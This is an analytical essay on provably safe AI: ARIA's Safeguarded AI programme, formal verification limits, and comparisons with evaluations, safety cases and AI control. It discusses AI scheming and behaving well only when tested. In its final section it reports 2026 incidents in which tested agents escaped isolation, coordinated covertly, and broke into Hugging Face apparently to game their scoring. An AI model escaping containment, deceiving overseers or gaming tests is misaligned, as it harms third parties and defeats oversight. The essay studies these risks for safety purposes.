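Omohundro also pointed to the world's roughly five million bridges, which people cross every day with good reason to feel safe. Engineers follow rules about structure and materials, and they know when those rules apply. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows every rule. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

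The theorem in Lean would show that the design follows the rules, not that the bridge will stand. It would still be valuable, since an AI might break a rule by mistake or on purpose without a human inspector noticing. But the rules are reliable because engineers have tested materials, studied collapses and added wide safety margins. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Unlike a bridge, a hostile AI might also search for conditions that its designers overlooked.

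Conservative models, like cautious rules about harm, work best when the safety margin requires little sacrifice. A bridge that can carry three times the expected load needs somewhat more steel, but an AI doctor that treated every poorly understood effect on the body as dangerous could hardly prescribe anything.

When asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his focus was protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and firm controls on the computing power available to AI systems. His replies largely succeed for these aims, because people design the infrastructure and can choose parts they understand well. He also wanted social institutions that an AI cannot manipulate. Dickson's objection applies fully to this aim, because a proof would need a model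 of how people respond to persuasion.

### Could a DNA synthesiser be proven safe?

DNA synthesis is a hard case because engineers design the machine but not the bodies its products might enter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit for each sequence a customer requests. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such a proof would need a model of biology that does not exist.

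People couldn't meet this requirement even in software, where they know the rules exactly. A programmer can prove that her program never writes outside its own memory, but she would need the code of every system it might contact to prove that it never triggers an undiscovered bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. A strand of DNA may contact thousands of kinds of molecule in a cell, and biologists don't have a full description of how they interact.

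Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that they don't need the claim being criticized. The same paper also proposes a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The proof requires some biology, but only a part that has been completely written down. Cells build proteins by reading DNA three letters at a time, and a 64-entry table lists what each triplet means. Most of the 20 standard amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have more than one triplet. If each had three, 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, different DNA sequences could encode the same protein of 100 amino acids.

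A program that compared a customer's order with a single listed spelling would miss almost all the others, but one that first translated the order into amino acids would catch them all, and engineers could prove that it does. In this case, a one-page world model makes the guarantee much stronger.

The guarantee would not cover a protein that differs from the listed one in a few places but does the same damage. Finding out whether it does the same damage requires knowing what happens in the body. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore defeats the requirement that no product be harmful, but not the requirement that the machine refuse a given list of proteins. Engineers could extend the list to similar proteins, but the machine would then refuse more harmless orders, and biologists would have to decide how similar a protein must be to go on the list.

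Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if the AI systems that people fear most are possible. To carry out complicated plans reliably, those systems would have to predict the world well.

This doesn't follow, because a defender needs a model that is right about every sequence anyone might order, while an attacker needs only one virus that works and can test candidates in a laboratory until one does. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in its weights, in a form that no person can audit, and even an accurate model of that kind would reach only the lower grades of the paper's scale.

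### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to test the idea in practice, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the original aims were to show that advanced AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

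The work had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would create languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then apply the resulting gatekeeper AI to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory and asked them for a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. These languages have to describe systems that combine very different kinds of mathematics. A power grid, for example, has switches that are on or off, voltages that vary continuously, and demand that nobody can predict exactly. Nine teams across the UK received funding for the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

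ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the programme needed would be developed without its help, and thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

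The agency then dropped its planned second phase, on applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access through a chatbot. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks.

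| | Original plan, 2024 | Revised plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper AI with verifiable safety guarantees | Open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a dedicated organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| First applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Secure software and hardware |
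| Intended effect | Consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a gatekeeper | Infrastructure that withstands attacks by people using AI |

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because the world model can consist largely of code and circuits. HACMS, the US programme that Dalrymple cites in support of flexHEG, also provides evidence that such proofs are useful in real machines. Ammann reports that its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered the software's security, not whether the helicopter would fly safely.

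*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for the cybersecurity work, which ARIA organises in eight-week sprints. An independent team attacks each system to look for weaknesses the proofs left open. This is a useful test of the assumptions as well as the code. By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

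The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and identified where a safeguarded AI might help. The team is still building and testing products with companies. By early December, ARIA had not announced a finished physical system with a proven safety guarantee.

ARIA's change of course is weak evidence for or against guaranteed safe AI. ARIA made the change because AI was advancing quickly and an agreement looked unlikely, not because a team had tried and failed to model a power grid. But it cancelled the phase that would have tested whether a team could model a grid and still run it profitably, so Dickson's doubts about the physical world remain largely untested.

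Some of the continuing theoretical work extends the argument about the spring. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that, like the energy of a weight slowed by friction, never increases as a system moves. Engineers can use one to prove that a machine settles or stays within limits. For a complicated machine, a neural network can learn the function and a verifier can check it, as with the safety certificates for small controllers. Ammann hopes to use this method for systems such as power grids. The verifier would still rely on equations for the grid, so engineers would have to measure how well those equations match the real grid.

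The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to transport, medical devices and industrial machinery, and to scientific models of the climate and epidemics. For the scientific models, she suggests the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but epidemiologists would still have to compare the model's predictions with real outbreaks.

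## Is provable safety the only way to control advanced AI?

Proof is probably not the only way to control advanced AI. The argument that it is the only way depends on assuming that if nobody has proven a system safe, no such proof exists. But the practical advice that follows from the argument is sound for large programs, which usually contain flaws that a capable attacker can find.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In their title they call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI, and in their abstract the only path that *guarantees* it. Later they call their approach likely the only way to avoid existential risk. If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, the abstract's version is true almost by definition. The claim about existential risk is much stronger, because people can avoid a catastrophe without a guarantee, as they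 have so far with nuclear war.

### The argument in six steps

The case for the bolder claim runs roughly as follows:

1. Every computer has a finite number of states.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a safety property of such a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI that is malicious, or that a malicious person controls, will find that way and use it.
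4. A system is therefore safe from such an AI only if a proof of its safety exists.
5. People can't rely on a proof that nobody has written down and checked, because an adversary can fake every other kind of evidence.
6. People therefore stay in control only if the systems they depend on carry machine-checked proofs.

### What the completeness theorem says

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that, in first-order logic, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a finite proof from those axioms. First-order logic is enough to express ordinary mathematics. So if a statement has no proof from the axioms, at least one structure satisfies them but violates the statement.

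That structure may not correspond to any real computer. For example, a program with unlimited memory could work through every possible proof in standard set theory and open a vault if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the vault will never open. But Gödel's separate *incompleteness* theorems of 1931 imply that a consistent set theory can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the vault stays shut. The completeness theorem then implies that there is a structure in which the vault opens, but only after a number of steps greater than any ordinary whole number. No adversary can run the program for that many steps, so a missing proof doesn't by itself give anyone a way in.

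The argument rules out such cases only if computers are finite, and for finite computers it doesn't depend on Gödel. For example, suppose an airlock has two doors that must never both be open, and its controller opens a door only if the other is shut. The airlock starts with both doors shut. It can move from there to either of two states with one door open, and from each of those it can only return to the start. A list of these three states proves that the rule holds, because no step leads from any of them to the state with both doors open. If a bug let the controller open both doors, a search through the reachable states would find the steps that lead there, and an attacker could follow them. For any finite machine whose steps are completely known, either a proof or an attack exists.

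### Proofs too long to find and keys too long to guess

Checking every state soon becomes impractical. A machine with only one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Invariants can make a proof far shorter than a list of states, but probably not for every true claim. A system may therefore be safe even though neither people nor AI will ever find a proof. The lack of a proof doesn't help an attacker, because a safe system has no flaw to exploit.

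Step 4 is therefore a weaker claim than it seems. It rules out systems for which no proof exists, but if a system is unverified, we know only that nobody has found one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone having written the proof. They object that people would then have to make decisions without a guarantee. This more modest claim, that people can't tell which unproven systems are safe, is much easier to defend.

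Contrary to step 3, a violation can also exist but be too hard for a powerful AI to find. Suppose a computer lets in anyone who enters the right 256-bit key. The statement "nobody without the key can ever get in" is false, because an outsider could guess the key by luck. But a billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 2 × 10^51 years on average. If the key is random and the computer gives no hints, intelligence doesn't help, because every untried key is equally likely to be right.

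What engineers can prove about this lock is a limit on probability. Someone who makes q guesses gets in with a probability of at most

q / 2^256

Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such limits among their challenge problems, so they would presumably accept this correction. It weakens their wording from "impossible" to "extremely unlikely for an attacker with limited computing power". In a real system, the attacker could also try to break the cryptography around the key, which relies on problems that nobody has proven to be hard.

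### Do unproven systems get broken?

How often an adversary will find a usable flaw is an empirical question, and experience with large programs favours Tegmark and Omohundro. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reports on tests of vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source programs for serving language models. These programs handle many users' requests at once on shared hardware, but conventional tools usually test one request at a time. Researchers at the University of Maryland therefore built GRIEF, a fuzzer that sends many overlapping requests.

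GRIEF found 16 vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed 10. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. In others, the program silently corrupted the answers to unrelated questions or froze. Users often mistake such errors for hallucinations, so a leak can go unnoticed for a long time.

Keystone, an ARIA-funded project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), aims to build model-serving software with machine-checked proofs. The proofs are difficult because of the techniques that make serving fast, such as reusing earlier work when two prompts begin with the same text and adding new requests to a batch that is already running. The team wants to prove that a server using these techniques still computes what a plain mathematical description of the task requires. Such a proof could rule out whole classes of the errors that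 GRIEF found, but the project has only recently begun.

The lack of a safety proof is a good warning sign that complicated software can be broken, but it is a much less reliable sign for simple mechanisms. For example, we don't need a machine-checked proof to know that a computer with no network hardware can't send email.

### Can people do without other evidence?

Step 5 is that only mathematical proof is fully trustworthy, because a clever adversary can fake any other evidence. Taken strictly, this would also rule out Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal, which needs evidence that a chip matches its design, that a sensor's reading is genuine, and that the specification says what people meant. Proofs can't supply this evidence because, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out, they don't connect a specification to the world.

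A weaker version of step 5 still holds. If a proof covers a million lines of code, an adversary can no longer mislead people about that code by fabricating reassuring test results. People can then concentrate on the specification and the hardware, where deception remains possible. This is a strong reason to use proofs, but only as one part of a larger argument for safety.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

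Some critics think verification must fail for a more basic reason. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a vault. Given any program P that has no access to the vault, one can write a new program that runs P and then opens the vault. The new program opens the vault exactly when P halts, so a checker that was always right could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

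These theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, so they don't strictly apply to real computers, whose states could in principle all be checked. In practice, checking them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Omohundro's point about engineering is a better reply, because people can design the systems they want to verify. A proof checker accepts only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, so it rejects some safe programs but never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Engineers can also put the vault behind a short, verified program that opens it only for a valid key. The theorem about the vault then holds whatever P does, even if P runs forever or does something nobody foresaw.

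*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar restriction in hardware to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The chip it describes can perform only the operations needed to run a transformer and has no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. Because the chip can do fewer things, a proof about it has fewer cases to cover.

This reply works when the guarded action is easy to recognise, as it is with a key. With harmful advice, the obstacle is the lack of a definition rather than Rice's theorem.

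More recently, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof, drawing on Gödel's work, that no finite set of guardrails (the protective rules developers build into AI) is robust against every adversarial prompt. The claim matters for systems that respond flexibly to whatever people type, but it can't hold for every conceivable system, since a program that gives the same refusal to every prompt can't be tricked into giving any other response.

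Vassilev's result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that guardrails of this kind will never give a guarantee, but he draws a different practical lesson, that developers should keep monitoring their systems and updating the defences so that attackers have to look for unknown flaws. On this view, security means making attacks difficult, which may be enough against ordinary criminals, but a superintelligent attacker might still find them easy.

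### Would verified software replace general AI?

Even a perfect safety method is of little use if developers prefer something else. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic calls verified software uncompetitive as a replacement for general AI. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether their programs have stated properties. He likes formal verification and welcomes AI that writes verified code, but he objects to exaggerated claims about the technique. He doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody would still have to deal with the risks.

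He also thinks it is unstable to build AI only as a tool, which answers questions but doesn't act. A user can turn the tool into an agent with a short loop of code that prompts it for a robot's next commands, sends them to the robot, and repeats.

Provable contracts partly answer the point about loops. If the hardware checks each command against limits on the robot's speed and reach, the check works the same way whether a person or a loop sent the command. But engineers have to be able to specify the limits, and they can't do that for much of the work people want from AI agents, such as negotiating a deal or managing a company's accounts.

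The effort of verifying conventional software is becoming less of an obstacle. Published verification projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, which is why verification has mostly been limited to a few critical components. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports the experience of a formal-methods specialist who built software and hardware with a fleet of AI agents. He found verification worth the effort because without it he couldn't have used what the agents produced so quickly. He doesn't claim his experience would generalise, and a specialist is the person most likely to succeed at this. Even if he is right, making it easier to prove things about explicit programs doesn't help with skills that nobody can write as one.

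Tegmark proposes to change the competition by law, making AGI illegal unless its developer can provide quantitative safety bounds, just as a company can't sell a drug without knowing how many patients will suffer side effects. Unverified systems would have no advantage in any country that enforced the law. If no developer could meet the requirement, the law would amount to a ban on AGI, which Tegmark might well prefer to uncontrolled AGI. The law would fail if developers moved to a country without one, a problem that a worldwide hardware standard also faces.

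The comparison with drugs also suggests a weaker standard than proof. A company learns a drug's side effects by trying it on a sample of patients, much as failure-free miles put an upper bound on a car's failure rate. An AI developer could likewise offer a quantitative safety bound from testing alone.

Test statistics are less reliable for AI than for drugs, because an AI might recognize a test and behave well only then, which a drug can't do. Attackers also try to make AI systems fail, whereas people don't try to provoke a drug's side effects. These differences are the best argument for demanding more than statistics, but they don't show that anyone can provide more for a large neural network.

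### What do other methods offer?

Evaluations have a great advantage over proofs because people can run them on today's language models. But BIML (2026), a research institute for machine-learning security, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* that no existing test can certify a system as secure. Published benchmarks, for instance, can leak into a model's training data. The institute also cites Berkeley research that found eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing any tasks.

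BIML's criticism agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro's, but its remedies differ. It recommends better development processes, control over training data and research on what happens inside models, none of which requires a formal proof. If its criticism is right, evaluations need support from other evidence, but not necessarily from mathematical proof.

Alignment training tries to give the model better behaviour in the first place. In the most common form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical paper which concludes that such training isn't safe against adversarial prompts if it makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. Suppose it reduces the chance of a forbidden answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Ordinary users will hardly ever see one. An attacker who tries 10,000 prompts, each with an independent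 chance of 1 in 10,000, will get at least one forbidden answer with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A company that trains its model carefully also can't control what others do with a copy. When Meta gave researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. Somebody soon turned another open-source model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It did no serious harm, but a more capable successor might. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly conclude that infrastructure has to be secure against AI that nobody has aligned.

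However, in situations nobody wrote a rule for, alignment training influences how a model uses the access people have deliberately given it, which no proof can currently do.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, which are supported by several kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification as one kind, alongside expert judgement and forecasts. A proof is strongest for claims that follow by deduction, such as that a model can't exceed its permissions. Reviewers still have to ask whether the version engineers verified matches the one they built.

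Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this type, which argues that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used it to work out how outsiders should review such arguments. They thank a DeepMind researcher for clarifying what the main claim meant before they started. A formal specification would have had to settle the claim's meaning in advance, which is one advantage of proofs. But nobody has a formal definition of scheming, and a safety case does not need one.

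In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware standard leaves the training stage unsettled. A safety case written before training can't include tests of the finished model, so it would have to rest largely on forecasts of the model's capabilities and on the barriers around it. Proofs could contribute most to the argument about the barriers.

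| Method | Usable on today's large language models? | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Yes | That a particular failure or ability exists | Failures that the tests don't trigger |
| Alignment training | Yes | Better behaviour in most situations, including unforeseen ones | Rare failures that an attacker can search for |
| Safety case | Yes | An explicit argument that others can challenge | Any weak claim the conclusion depends on |
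| Formal proof | For the software and permissions around the model | That a stated rule holds in every case the proof covers | Anything the specification or the model of the world leaves out |

AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm a model can do even if it is hostile. One researcher in the field, quoted in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, said his survival plan relied heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging into remote computers, and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken. A single bug in such a program can defeat a plan for supervising an AI, so verification would strengthen other methods even if it never replaced them.

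Proponents of provable safety will also need those other methods to get safely through the period before all AI runs on proven infrastructure. Omohundro expects that period to be the most dangerous, and accepts that an AI hidden outside the infrastructure could be a huge problem.

### Could proofs have prevented the escapes of 2026?

AI agents left their test environments several times in 2026. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure of the intrusion and its 27 July technical timeline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In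 other incidents that year, people had misconfigured the test environment.

Several different rules failed in these incidents, and most of them can be stated without defining harm.

| Rule | Can people specify it? | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can send data outside the test network | Yes | Every connection, including minor services such as the lookup of internet addresses |
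| Agents can't communicate with one another | Yes, though timing and shared memory make it harder | Everything the agents share, such as storage and caches |
| The test environment is set up as planned | Yes | The settings in use on the day, as well as the plan |
| Nobody enters another company's computers without permission | Largely, as a rule about credentials | That company's own software |
| Agents do only what their testers intended | No agreed version | The agents' behaviour in every situation |

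This is good evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to begin with simple, well-specified requirements. An agent might escape through a bug in the software that isolates it, and a proof about that software could rule the bug out. But if testers had deliberately left a connection open, for example to download software, an agent could use it even if the isolation software provably met its specification. A proof would help only if the specification treated that connection as a way out.

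RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* shows what stronger isolation might look like. Its design divides the facility into separate zones, verifies the protocols that connect them, and uses data diodes, which are hardware links that carry information in only one direction. These barriers are meant to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models, but they would also restrict an agent inside. The tradeoff is limited connectivity and fixed software, which is reasonable for a dangerous test but a serious restriction for a product that people expect to browse the web.

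The incidents don't show that only proofs could have worked. Testers could run a hacking test against simulated targets on computers with no physical connection to the internet, which requires careful engineering and someone to check the cables, but no new theorem. Proofs become more valuable when the system must stay connected, because the barrier is then software that has to allow some traffic and block the rest.

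The last rule in the table is the one isolation can't enforce. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test would score them. A proven barrier could have kept them inside the test, but they would still have been willing to break into another company's computers for a better score. A customer who later connects the same model to the internet is relying on it no longer being willing to do that.
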